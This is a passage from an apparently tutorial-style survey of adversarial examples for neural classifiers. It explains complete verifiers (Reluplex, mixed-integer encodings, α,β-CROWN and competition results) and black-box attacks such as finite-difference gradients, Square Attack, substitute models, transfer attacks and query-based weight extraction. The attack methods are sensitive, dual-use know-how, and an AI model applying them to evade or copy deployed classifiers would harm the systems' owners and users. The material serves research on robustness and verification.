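*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this work by postponing the choice. Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that combines logical search with a method for a particular kind of arithmetic. In Reluplex, that method is simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. Some variables are free to change, and the equations determine the rest. If a variable is outside its allowed range, simplex changes its value to bring it back. If the equations determine that variable, simplex first rewrites them so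 that the variable trades places with a free one, a step called a pivot.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. It repairs variables that are out of range first, and mismatched ReLUs afterwards. This is how it could solve the small network at ε = 0.2, starting from the original input to keep the example short:

| Step | x1 | x2 | t1 | h1 | t2 | h2 | Margin | What is still wrong |
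|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | The margin must be 0 or less |
| Raise h1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.075 | 1 | 1 | 0 | h1 should be ReLU(−0.1) = 0 |
| Raise t1 to match h1 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |

In the last step, x1 rises with t1, and x2 falls by the same amount because t2 stays at 1. The values in the rows between the first and the last don't correspond to any real run of the network, which lets the search pass the bend at x1 = 0.6. A gradient method can only move through real inputs, and at all the real inputs near the start, the slope points the other way.

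The two logits are equal at the point found. Simplex uses non-strict inequalities (≤ rather than <), so ties count as solutions. A user who wants a clear misclassification can require a margin of, say, −0.01 or less.

Fixing one ReLU can push another variable out of range, and correcting that variable can break the ReLU again, so the repairs may never settle. When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two, with the ReLU's input at most zero in one half and at least zero in the other. If some variable in a half is out of range and no free variable has room to correct it, that half has no solution. If neither half has a solution, the whole problem has none. The limit of five is what worked well in tests of Reluplex.

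Every split also narrows the ranges of other variables, which can fix more ReLUs as active or inactive without splitting them. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to fix the rest.

The worst case is still bad. Katz and colleagues show that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but every known algorithm for finding one can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. One way to see why is to hide a logic puzzle in a network. Take a formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", all of which must be true, with one input for each variable. Two formulas are enough:

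```
ReLU(1 − number of true terms in the clause)    is 1 if the clause is false, and 0 if it is true
ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)                          is 0 only if x is 0 or 1 (for x between 0 and 1)
```

An input that makes all of these zero satisfies the formula, so a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) includes 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four programs solved all of them, so problems of this kind are not always hard in practice.

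Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They first compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours. Two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second or so and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

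Harder properties took far longer. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. Solvers have improved greatly since then. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 problems in the standard set based on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

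### From yes or no to a minimum distance

Reluplex answers yes or no for one budget. To find the minimum distance, the user repeats the question, halving the interval each time. On the small network, the gradient methods have already found an example at 0.3, so the search starts between 0 and 0.3:

| Budget ε | Is there an adversarial example? | The minimum is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | no | 0.15 and 0.3 |
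| 0.225 | yes | 0.15 and 0.225 |
| 0.1875 | yes | 0.15 and 0.1875 |
| 0.16875 | no | 0.16875 and 0.1875 |
| 0.178125 | yes | 0.16875 and 0.178125 |

Five more queries would narrow the interval to about 0.0003. When the answer is "yes", the solver also returns an actual input. The distance to that input can serve as the new upper end of the interval, and it may be well below the budget.

### The mixed-integer encoding

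Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace the "or" with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. A linear program with some variables of this kind is a mixed-integer program, and commercial solvers for these have decades of engineering behind them. Suppose that a ReLU has input t and output h, and that t is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The encoding is:

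```
h ≤ t − l·(1 − a)
h ≥ t
h ≤ u·a
h ≥ 0
a = 0 or 1
```

If a = 0 (the "off" state), the third and fourth lines force h to be 0, and the second then requires t ≤ 0. If a = 1, the first two lines force h to equal t, and the fourth then requires t ≥ 0. In each case the remaining inequalities hold automatically.

A ReLU needs the variable a only if it is unstable, meaning that its input can be negative or positive within the region. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always on, and h = t replaces the five lines. If u is at most zero, it is always off, and h = 0 replaces them. At ε = 0.2 on the small network, t2 is between 0.6 and 1.4, so h2 is stable. Only h1 is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 0.1. The whole problem therefore has one binary variable and two branches, each of them a small linear program:

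| Budget ε | Range of t1 | Lowest margin with h1 off | Lowest margin with h1 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.15 to −0.05 | 0.5 at (0.45, 0.45) | impossible |
| 0.15 | −0.25 to 0.05 | 0.3 at (0.35, 0.35) | 0.2 at (0.65, 0.35) |
| 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.1 | 0.2 at (0.3, 0.3) | −0.2 at (0.7, 0.3) |

At ε = 0.2, the "on" branch contains the adversarial example that PGD found only from a lucky starting point. At ε = 0.15, both minima are positive. This proves that the network classifies no input within the budget as B, which a gradient search cannot prove however long it runs.

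The solver can also minimise the distance directly, without repeated queries, by treating ε as a variable and finding the smallest value at which the margin reaches zero. The "off" branch gives 0.3, at (0.2, 0.2), and the "on" branch gives 0.175, at (0.675, 0.325), so the exact L-infinity minimum is 0.175. Following the gradient from the original input gives 0.3. L1 distance also keeps the problem linear, while L2 distance makes the objective quadratic, which some mixed-integer solvers accept. For the small network, the exact L2 minimum is 0.198, as found in the previous section, while the descent methods give 0.424.

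Solvers usually avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones by first letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program whose solutions include all those of the original. If the linear program has no solution with a wrong class, neither does the original problem. If it has one in which every a is 0 or 1, that solution is a real adversarial example. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional a, fixes it at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process on each of the two resulting problems.

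### Tighter bounds and fewer unstable ReLUs

The looser problem is only useful if l and u are close to the true range of t, so Tjeng and colleagues put much of their effort into computing these bounds. The quickest way is interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest possible contributions of a unit's inputs to get l and the largest to get u. It gives exact ranges in the first layer, where the features vary independently. In later layers the ranges grow too wide, because interval arithmetic does not account for several units depending on the same features. A linear program over all the earlier layers gives a narrower range but takes longer.

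The procedure first uses interval arithmetic to check whether each ReLU is always on or always off. It solves linear programs only for the units that this leaves undecided. Bounds can also rule out classes. If a class's highest possible logit is below another class's lowest, the network can never predict that class, so the solver can drop it.

They tested three design choices by removing them one at a time, on a network for handwritten digits with ε = 0.1:

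| Version | Mean seconds per image | Share of images that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 | 0 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without trying intervals first | 7.8 | 0 |
| Bounds that hold for every valid image, not just those within ε | 58 | 0.5% |
| One number M for both bounds (l = −M, u = M) | 4,598 | 3% |

The third row excludes a one-time calculation of about an hour. The last row shows that a careless encoding can make solving much slower. All four versions describe the same network, but the one with symmetric bounds took about 1,300 times as long.

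On small networks that classify digits, the full method found the exact smallest adversarial perturbations in L-infinity norm roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from another paper, so different hardware may explain part of the gap, but surely not most of it.

One might expect the cost to depend on the size of the network. It depends much more on how many ReLUs are unstable, as these averages for digit classifiers at ε = 0.1 show:

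| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, trained to make proofs easier | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional network, trained to make proofs easier | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer of 500 units, trained with a different kind of bound | 500 | 298 | 312 |

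(Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.) The first two networks have the same architecture, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs took almost 40 times as long. The network that took longest is nearly the smallest in the table. Its true average is higher than 312 seconds, because the solver timed out after 20 minutes on 16% of the images.

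These networks differ in the number of unstable ReLUs and also in how many of the nine wrong classes the solver could rule out in advance. It could rule out an average of 6.6 for the first network, 3.1 for the second and none for the slowest. Both differences probably come from how tight the bounds are.

The solver's work also varies widely between images, which averages don't show. On the network trained with PGD, at least half of the images needed no branching, while one in a hundred needed more than 20,000 linear programs.

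Raising ε makes more ReLUs unstable. On the first network in the table, which was trained for ε = 0.1, their number rose abruptly once ε passed 0.102, so a solver that is fast at one ε may be slow at a slightly larger one.

A network's owner can speed up the solver by setting small weights to zero. Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer of the 500-unit network and the smallest 25% in the second, then rescaled the rest. The time per image fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16% to 3%, while the error on ordinary test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The solver's results apply to the modified network and may not hold for the original.

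### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Even one linear program per branch is slow when a network has millions of weights. The leading verifiers instead use bound propagation, which needs only matrix multiplications. It bounds each unstable ReLU with one straight line above and another below. It then works backwards from the output, replacing the ReLUs with these lines, until it has a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input features.

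At ε = 0.15, t1 runs from −0.25 to 0.05, so the line above h1 is (x1 − 0.35)/6. Substituting it gives:

```
margin  =  x1 + x2 − 8·h1 − 0.4
        ≥  x1 + x2 − (8/6)·(x1 − 0.35) − 0.4
        =  x2 − x1/3 + 0.067
```

The minimum of a linear function over an L-infinity budget is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the fast gradient sign method. Here the minimum is 0.4 − 0.15 × 4/3 = 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 everywhere within the budget, which proves that there is no adversarial example.

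On this network the bound happens to be exact. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer, and the bound often falls below zero although the true margin does not. Plain interval arithmetic already has this problem on the small network, and so can show how branching cures it:

| Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.15 | Whole region | h1 off | h1 on |
|---|---|---|---|
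| Interval arithmetic | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| True minimum | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Over the whole region, interval arithmetic combines the smallest h2, which occurs only at x1 = 0.35, with the largest h1, which occurs only at x1 = 0.65, even though no input produces both. Splitting on h1 narrows the range of x1 in each half. Both bounds are then positive, which completes the proof.

This is branch and bound:

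```
1  run a gradient search; if it finds a misclassified input, return it
2  start a list that holds only the whole region
3  while the list is not empty:
4      compute a lower bound on the margin for many parts at once
5      remove the parts whose bound is above zero
6      if a misclassified input turns up, return it
7      split each remaining part in two, on an unstable ReLU or an input feature
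8  return "no adversarial example exists"
```

When every ReLU in a part is fixed, the network is linear there, and a linear program can determine exactly whether that part contains an adversarial example. The procedure therefore reaches the right answer for ReLU networks, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Splitting on input features works well when there are few, as in the collision-avoidance networks, but splitting on ReLUs is usually better when the input has thousands of pixels.

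A team led from the University of Illinois maintains α,β-CROWN, the best-known program of this type. The α stands for the slopes of the lines below the unstable ReLUs. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, and the program adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. The β stands for multipliers that bring the conditions from earlier splits, such as t1 ≥ 0, into the calculation. Poor values of α and β make the bound looser but never wrong. Ladner and colleagues also describe the program's use of cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds, and of a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

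Line 1 of the procedure uses PGD to look for a counterexample and plays no part in proofs. A single misclassified input settles the question, and PGD often finds one within a second, while a solver might create thousands of branches before reaching the same input. SuperSimple, a minimal program that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition as a baseline, runs PGD, then bound propagation, and never branches. It still found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

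Most of those counterexamples came from one set of small sentence classifiers, on which both programs found the same 662. On everything else, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520. The difference is largest on a set of artificial problems designed so that PGD would miss their counterexamples. SuperSimple found none there, and α,β-CROWN found 45. So a gradient search is a good first step, but a solver that used nothing else to find counterexamples would miss many.

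### What verifiers can do in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 questions in total. Not all of them are about adversarial examples. Some ask whether a controller keeps a system stable, or whether a network's predictions for a power grid respect physical limits, but the solver's task is the same. The networks range from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. Each question had its own time limit, often a minute or two. These are the results of the four highest-scoring programs, with the baseline for comparison:

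| Program | Violated (counterexample found) | Proved | Unresolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 209 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 736 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,822 |

The last column includes questions that a program did not attempt. Vibecheck, in second place, is a new program that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Like α,β-CROWN, it combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

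Of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN failed to answer correctly, 190 belong to five sets of image classifiers. The largest group, 77, involves two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, at a perturbation budget of 1/255. But α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which is about 2,000 times as large. This is partly because the transformer set excludes every image that a simpler method could prove, while some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers also multiply variables by one another, and straight lines approximate products poorly.

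A program named ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs confirmation because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets and came tenth overall. The designers of the transformer set had also removed the images for which a long PGD search found an adversarial example, so a counterexample was unlikely to expose a false proof.

The organisers counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from another program, nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN. These include answers whose counterexample was missing or failed the organisers' check. Programs can have bugs and their arithmetic rounds, so even a complete verifier, which in theory makes no mistakes, can give a wrong answer.

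Some cases remain unresolved even with longer time limits. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to make robustness proofs possible, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It timed out on 5% of the questions overall, and on 14% for one of the networks.

### What the encoding assumes

The solver needs the exact weights, because its answer applies only to the network that the constraints describe. Suppose the small network is encoded with the weight 8 when the deployed network has 9. At ε = 0.17, the solver correctly proves that the encoded network has no adversarial example, with a lowest margin of 0.04. But in the deployed network, the margin at (0.67, 0.33) is −0.03, so that point is an adversarial example. A gradient search on slightly wrong weights can still return an input that works on the real network, and one run of that network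 will confirm it, whereas there is no comparably quick check for a proof.

The solver must also be able to express or bound every operation in the network. The mixed-integer encoding represents linear layers, ReLUs and maximum functions exactly. It can't do this for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, so programs like α,β-CROWN enclose them between lines and split their input range where the lines are too far apart. The solver can leave out a softmax at the output because the softmax never changes the predicted class.

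The region and the property must also be written as constraints the solver accepts. An L-infinity budget is a set of simple inequalities, and so is the range from 0 to 1 for pixels. A limit on the number of changed features would need another binary variable for each feature. The solver searches only the region these constraints define, and they can't express requirements such as an input looking the same to a person or malware still doing its damage.

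Finally, the branching has to remain manageable. A complete verifier with a time limit can also return "don't know", and does so more often as the perturbation budget grows and more ReLUs become unstable.

The solver's guarantee does not depend on usable gradients. Multiplying both logits of the small network by 200 made the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero, which stopped PGD. The same change multiplies the margin by 200 everywhere without changing its sign, so the lowest margins at ε = 0.15 become 60 and 40 and the proof still holds. The competition includes a harder set of traffic-sign classifiers built around the sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions on these classifiers, but no program proved any of the remaining nine.

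## What each method must know, and what can be done with less

Entering 8 for a weight that is really 9 made a solver's proof false, although a gradient search could have coped with the same mistake. The four families differ just as much in the other things they need to know:

| | Loss gradient (PGD) | Saliency map (JSMA) | Minimum distance (Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, FAB) | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
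| Weights | Only to get derivatives | Only to get derivatives | Only to get derivatives | All of them, exactly |
| Loss gradient | Yes | No | Gradient of the margin or a similar penalty | No |
| Logits | For the margin and DLR losses | Yes, or softmax outputs | Yes | Yes, as formulas |
| Full Jacobian | No | The target's row and the sum of the others; every row for Maximal JSMA | One row per class compared for DeepFool and FAB; not for Carlini-Wagner | No |
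| Activation functions | Any with informative slopes | Any with informative slopes | Any with informative slopes | Piecewise linear ones exactly, smooth ones within bounds |
| Preprocessing and defence code | Must run and have derivatives | Must run and have derivatives | Must run and have derivatives | Must be written as constraints |
| Training data | No | No | No | No |
| Valid input range | For clipping | For the limit on each feature | For clipping or the tanh substitution | As constraints |
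| Geometric assumption | The loss rises from the start to a misclassified region | The slope at a feature's current value predicts the effect of a large change | The slope at the start leads to the nearest boundary | None about slopes, but few enough unstable ReLUs to finish |

The first three families use the weights only to compute derivatives. If an online service returned a gradient with each answer, PGD could attack it without access to the weights. A constraint solver needs the weights themselves, because they are the coefficients of its constraints.

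For all four families, a resizing step or noise filter in front of the network counts as part of the model. A gradient method has to run that step and differentiate it, or approximate it where it has no derivative. A constraint solver needs the step written as equations, which is usually harder.

Each of the four methods needs one input that the model classifies correctly. The searcher can take this input from anywhere, so none of the methods needs the training data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list the training loss among the things that standard PGD uses, but the searcher can run PGD with a different loss instead, such as the margin loss.

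### Estimating gradients from scores

A searcher who can see the class scores but not the weights can measure the derivatives. The finite-difference method changes one feature slightly in each direction and divides the difference in the loss by the distance between the two points. *Output Randomization* (2021) gives the symmetric version:

```
g_i ≈ ( L(x + h·e_i, y) − L(x − h·e_i, y) ) / 2h
```

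Here h is a small step, and e_i is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The formula needs two queries per feature, or 1,568 for one gradient of a 784-pixel MNIST image. A PGD run of 40 steps would need 62,720 queries. For a colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives a figure of 536,406 queries per gradient. A one-sided version, which compares each changed input with the original, needs about half as many queries but is less accurate.

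Every query returns the scores of all the classes, so the same 1,568 queries also give the full Jacobian. JSMA therefore needs no more queries per step than PGD. The Carlini-Wagner approach also works with estimated gradients. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes ZOO, which uses them to minimise a similar objective.

The result depends on h. On the two-input network at (0.5, 0.5), h = 0.01 gives (−0.354, −0.354), which is the exact gradient and points the wrong way, as before. With h = 0.2, the queries for x1 fall on both sides of the bend at 0.6, and the estimate is (0.45, −0.35). One sign step of 0.2 then reaches (0.7, 0.3), an adversarial example that PGD misses when it starts from the original input. This is luck, since a step as large as the budget usually gives a poor estimate of the slope. A very small h amplifies noise. If the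 model adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each loss value, the estimate's error has standard deviation σ/(√2·h). With σ and h both at 0.01, that is 0.71, twice the size of the derivative. Randomising the outputs can therefore serve as a defence, although a searcher can reduce the noise by averaging over more queries.

To save queries, a searcher can move all the features at once in a random direction, multiply the measured slope by that direction, and average the results over many directions. The number of directions can be far smaller than the number of features, but the gradient estimate is then noisier. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found that the method of drawing the directions hardly mattered.

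### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do not estimate a gradient at all. Their method for L-infinity distance needs only the scores:

```
1  add a pattern of vertical stripes to x, each stripe +ε or −ε
2  repeat until the image is misclassified or the queries run out:
3      choose a random square of pixels (the squares shrink during the run)
4      in each colour channel, set the whole square to +ε or to −ε
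5      keep the new version if its margin is lower
```

The experiment covered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries each. The search failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception v3 and on none for two other networks. Successful runs on Inception v3 took 197 queries on average, far fewer than finite differences need for a single gradient. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

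The method assumes the input is an image. Convolutional networks process small square patches, so a square of changed pixels can fill many patches completely. Scattering the changed pixels over the image raised the average number of queries on a third network, ResNet-50, from 73 to 339. Squares would have no such advantage on a table of customer records, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated.

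Attacks that used less knowledge of the model were not always weaker. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, using an L2 budget of 2. PGD with 100 restarts left an accuracy of 59.8%, while a single run of the L2 version of their random search left 16.7%. They attribute PGD's failure to gradient masking. Under L-infinity distance, random search left an accuracy of 88.25%, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack of the time, but it used 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each.

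On the two-input network with ε = 0.2, a random search would find an adversarial example almost immediately, because (0.7, 0.3) is one of only four corners of the search region.

### Training a substitute

If the model returns only a class, finite differences are useless, because a small change to one feature almost never changes the class. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* by training a network of their own, a substitute, to imitate the target:

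```
1  collect a few inputs of the right kind
2  repeat for several rounds:
3      ask the target for the label of each new input
4      train the substitute on all the labelled inputs
5      for each input x with label c, add a new input
       x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's output for c)
6  search the substitute for adversarial examples, and try them on the target
```

Line 5 doubles the dataset each round and places the new inputs where the substitute's output changes quickly. Substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

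Their first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that did not disclose the model's design or weights. Starting from 150 test images, they trained a substitute with 81% accuracy and ran the fast gradient sign method on it with ε = 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and used 6,400 labels, the substitute was only 67% accurate, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples still fooled MetaMind's classifier. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples they were given. The MetaMind figures include images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway, about 5% of the total, and ε = 0.3 allows large changes to each pixel.

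The substitute's design seems to matter, although Papernot and colleagues say it has little effect. With ε = 0.4, the share of adversarial examples that worked on the target ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs. It dropped most when they removed all the convolutional layers.

An attack that uses a substitute model needs derivatives only from the substitute. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the approach therefore works on targets such as decision trees, which have no gradient. The attacker can also still use the substitute's gradients when a defence hides the target's.

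Newer work mostly skips the queries and takes an existing network as the substitute. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared such methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. These are the percentages of examples built on ResNet-50 that each network misclassified:

| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT, a vision transformer |
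|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| The same with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

Ten small steps work far better than one large step on the source network, but worse on the other two. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the longer search exploiting details that only the source network has. OPS counters this by computing gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, which favours changes that work more generally.

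Making a network predict a chosen class is much harder. With a target class, OPS succeeds on only 19.7% of the images for VGG-16 and 13.0% for ViT. L2T, the best of the methods that transform the input, reaches 80.5% and 41.5%. All these networks were also trained on the same collection of photographs. An attacker with access to neither similar data nor a model trained on it should expect lower rates.

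### What a proof about a substitute is worth

Suppose someone has trained a substitute for the two-input network, and the substitute's margin is the smaller of x1 + x2 − 0.4 and 0.7 − x1. Two ReLUs can compute this margin. The substitute agrees with the target's label on 96.4% of the square.

When run on the substitute, DeepFool moves straight right and returns (0.704, 0.5). The target's margin there is −0.028, so the example transfers. It is 0.204 from the original, less than half the distance DeepFool moved when run on the target, because the substitute has no misleading slope at (0.5, 0.5).

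With a budget of ε = 0.19, a solver correctly proves that the substitute has no adversarial example, since its margin is at least 0.01 everywhere in the region. But the target has one at (0.69, 0.31), where its margin is −0.12. A proof about the substitute doesn't rule out adversarial examples for the target, however well the two agree on average, because they may still disagree at some inputs in the region.

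A solver could in principle close this gap. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, join two networks into one and have a verifier search for the largest difference between their outputs over a whole region. If that difference is small enough, a proof about one network also holds for the other. But the search needs the weights of both networks, and anyone who has the target's weights can verify the target directly.

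### Recovering the weights from queries

For some ReLU networks, queries are enough to work out the weights. Such a network is linear except where a ReLU switches on or off. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, give the quantity that exposes these bends:

```
f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2·f(x)
```

The second difference, f(x + h) + f(x − h) − 2f(x), is zero wherever f is linear. For logit B of the small network and a step of 0.01 in x1, it is zero until the search gets close to x1 = 0.6, where the second difference reaches 0.48 + 0.40 − 0.80 = 0.08. Dividing by the step gives the weight 8, and the position of the bend gives the bias. An outside observer can't tell whether the network computes 8·ReLU(x1 − 0.6) or ReLU(8·x1 − 4.8), but these are the same function, so a solver gives the same answer for both.

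An attack on a deeper network recovers one layer at a time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports doing this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. The attack needs exact logits, and its running time grows polynomially with the network's size. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) uses class labels instead of logits by tracing where the decision boundary bends.

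Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that some ReLUs in trained networks almost never switch off, so a searcher almost never finds their bends. In the small network, h2 is on for every valid input, which does no harm because it only adds a linear term to logit A. In a deep network, errors from such a ReLU spread to later layers and can stop the attack. The number of queries needed to see it switch can grow exponentially with depth, so they infer the missing weights from bends in the next layer.

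In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same team (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) then carried out the whole label-only attack on trained networks, recovering digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack assumes a known design, fully connected layers, high-precision arithmetic and a target that accepts any real numbers as input, even ones that are not valid pixel values. For convolutional networks, Liu and colleagues remove the need to know the design by inferring it from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the recovered weights.

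With exact logits and a small network, this probably gives a solver what it needs. The recovered weights still contain small errors, so a proof carries over to the original network only if its lowest margin exceeds the largest difference these errors can cause. Labels alone leave the logits' overall scale undetermined, which doesn't matter to a solver. But 98% agreement on random inputs doesn't limit how far the copy can differ from the original on other inputs, and *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) stresses that matching predictions do not identify a network's parameters. Most deployed networks can't be recovered this way in any case. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that these attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple networks, which rules out the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies.

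### Inputs that have to obey rules

Unlike pixels, the columns of a table usually can't vary independently within their ranges. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule: which features can change, what types and ranges they can have, and how they must relate to one another, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. Of the 53 studies they reviewed, 33 dealt with which features can change and 28 with relations, but only 13 handled all three kinds.

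*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) counts far fewer, naming only one earlier attack on tabular models that supports relations between features. Some of the difference may come from different definitions of support. Several methods use a generative model to keep records realistic, and Dyrmishi and colleagues say such models often have difficulty enforcing complex relations.

The two-input network shows why relations between features are difficult to handle. Suppose x1 and x2 are shares of a whole, so x1 + x2 must equal 1, and ε is 0.2. From (0.5, 0.5), PGD lowers both features, which breaks the rule. Resetting x2 to 1 − x1 restores the rule but undoes PGD's progress, because the margin is 0.6 at every valid point up to x1 = 0.6. JSMA also fails, because it changes one feature or moves two in the same direction, and both break the rule. DeepFool restricted to valid points has no slope to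 follow. A solver needs only x1 + x2 = 1 as an extra constraint, and it returns (0.675, 0.325), at a distance of 0.175.

Mixed-integer solvers can handle many rules of this kind. A fixed feature becomes an equation. A category becomes a set of 0-or-1 variables that add up to 1, and a rule such as "no salary if unemployed" becomes an inequality containing one of those variables. Products of features, such as an interest rate times a balance, are harder and may need approximation.

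Gradient methods handle rules less directly. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) adds a penalty to the loss for each broken rule and checks every result at the end. It also repairs some broken rules during the search, but only those that set one feature equal to an expression, so that fixing one rule doesn't break another. If the gradient searches fail, the attack moves on to an evolutionary search, which needs no derivatives. Minimum-distance methods can use the same penalties. *CaFA* (2025) reports that repairing finished examples with a separate logic solver has worked badly. This is unsurprising, because such a solver works from the rules alone, without the classifier, and can easily undo the misclassification.

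Searches that need only the model's predicted labels can also be adapted to respect limits on the input. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) modifies two of them to keep binary features at 0 or 1, use only valid categories and leave uneditable features unchanged.

Program files are harder still, because a detector may turn a file into a list of properties, and a search can return a list that no working program has. JSMA can restrict itself to additions known to be safe, as in the attack on Android apps that only added entries to the manifest. A solver can apply the same restriction, but someone still has to build the file and test it. Text raises similar problems, since words are discrete and replacing one can change the meaning of a sentence.

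### Is white-box access realistic?

Critics say that few real attackers have the model's weights. *Prior Convictions* (2018) calls query access more realistic, and Papernot and colleagues add that attackers see labels more often than probabilities. Gilmer and colleagues complained that research on adversarial examples concentrated on abstract scenarios with no direct relevance to any specific security problem, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum, who cite them, think this is still partly true. Real attackers also face limits that an L2 distance doesn't measure. Queries may be expensive or attract attention, and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* notes that a person may check the system's decisions.

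Defenders of white-box tests argue, as Carlini and colleagues did, that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. They don't claim that attackers with full knowledge are common. Sheatsley and colleagues chose white-box access for their comparison because it produces the closest adversarial examples. Secrecy is also a weak defence, since weights can leak and some developers publish them.

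On undefended models, attacks seem to succeed about as often with only scores or labels as with the weights. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected published success rates on ImageNet and found 96% to 100% for attacks that used the weights, 98.5% for one that used scores and 99.5% for one that used only labels. Transfer attacks averaged between 72% and 93%, apart from one at 19%. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different distances and budgets. It also doesn't cover defended models, on which none of these transfer attacks had been tried.

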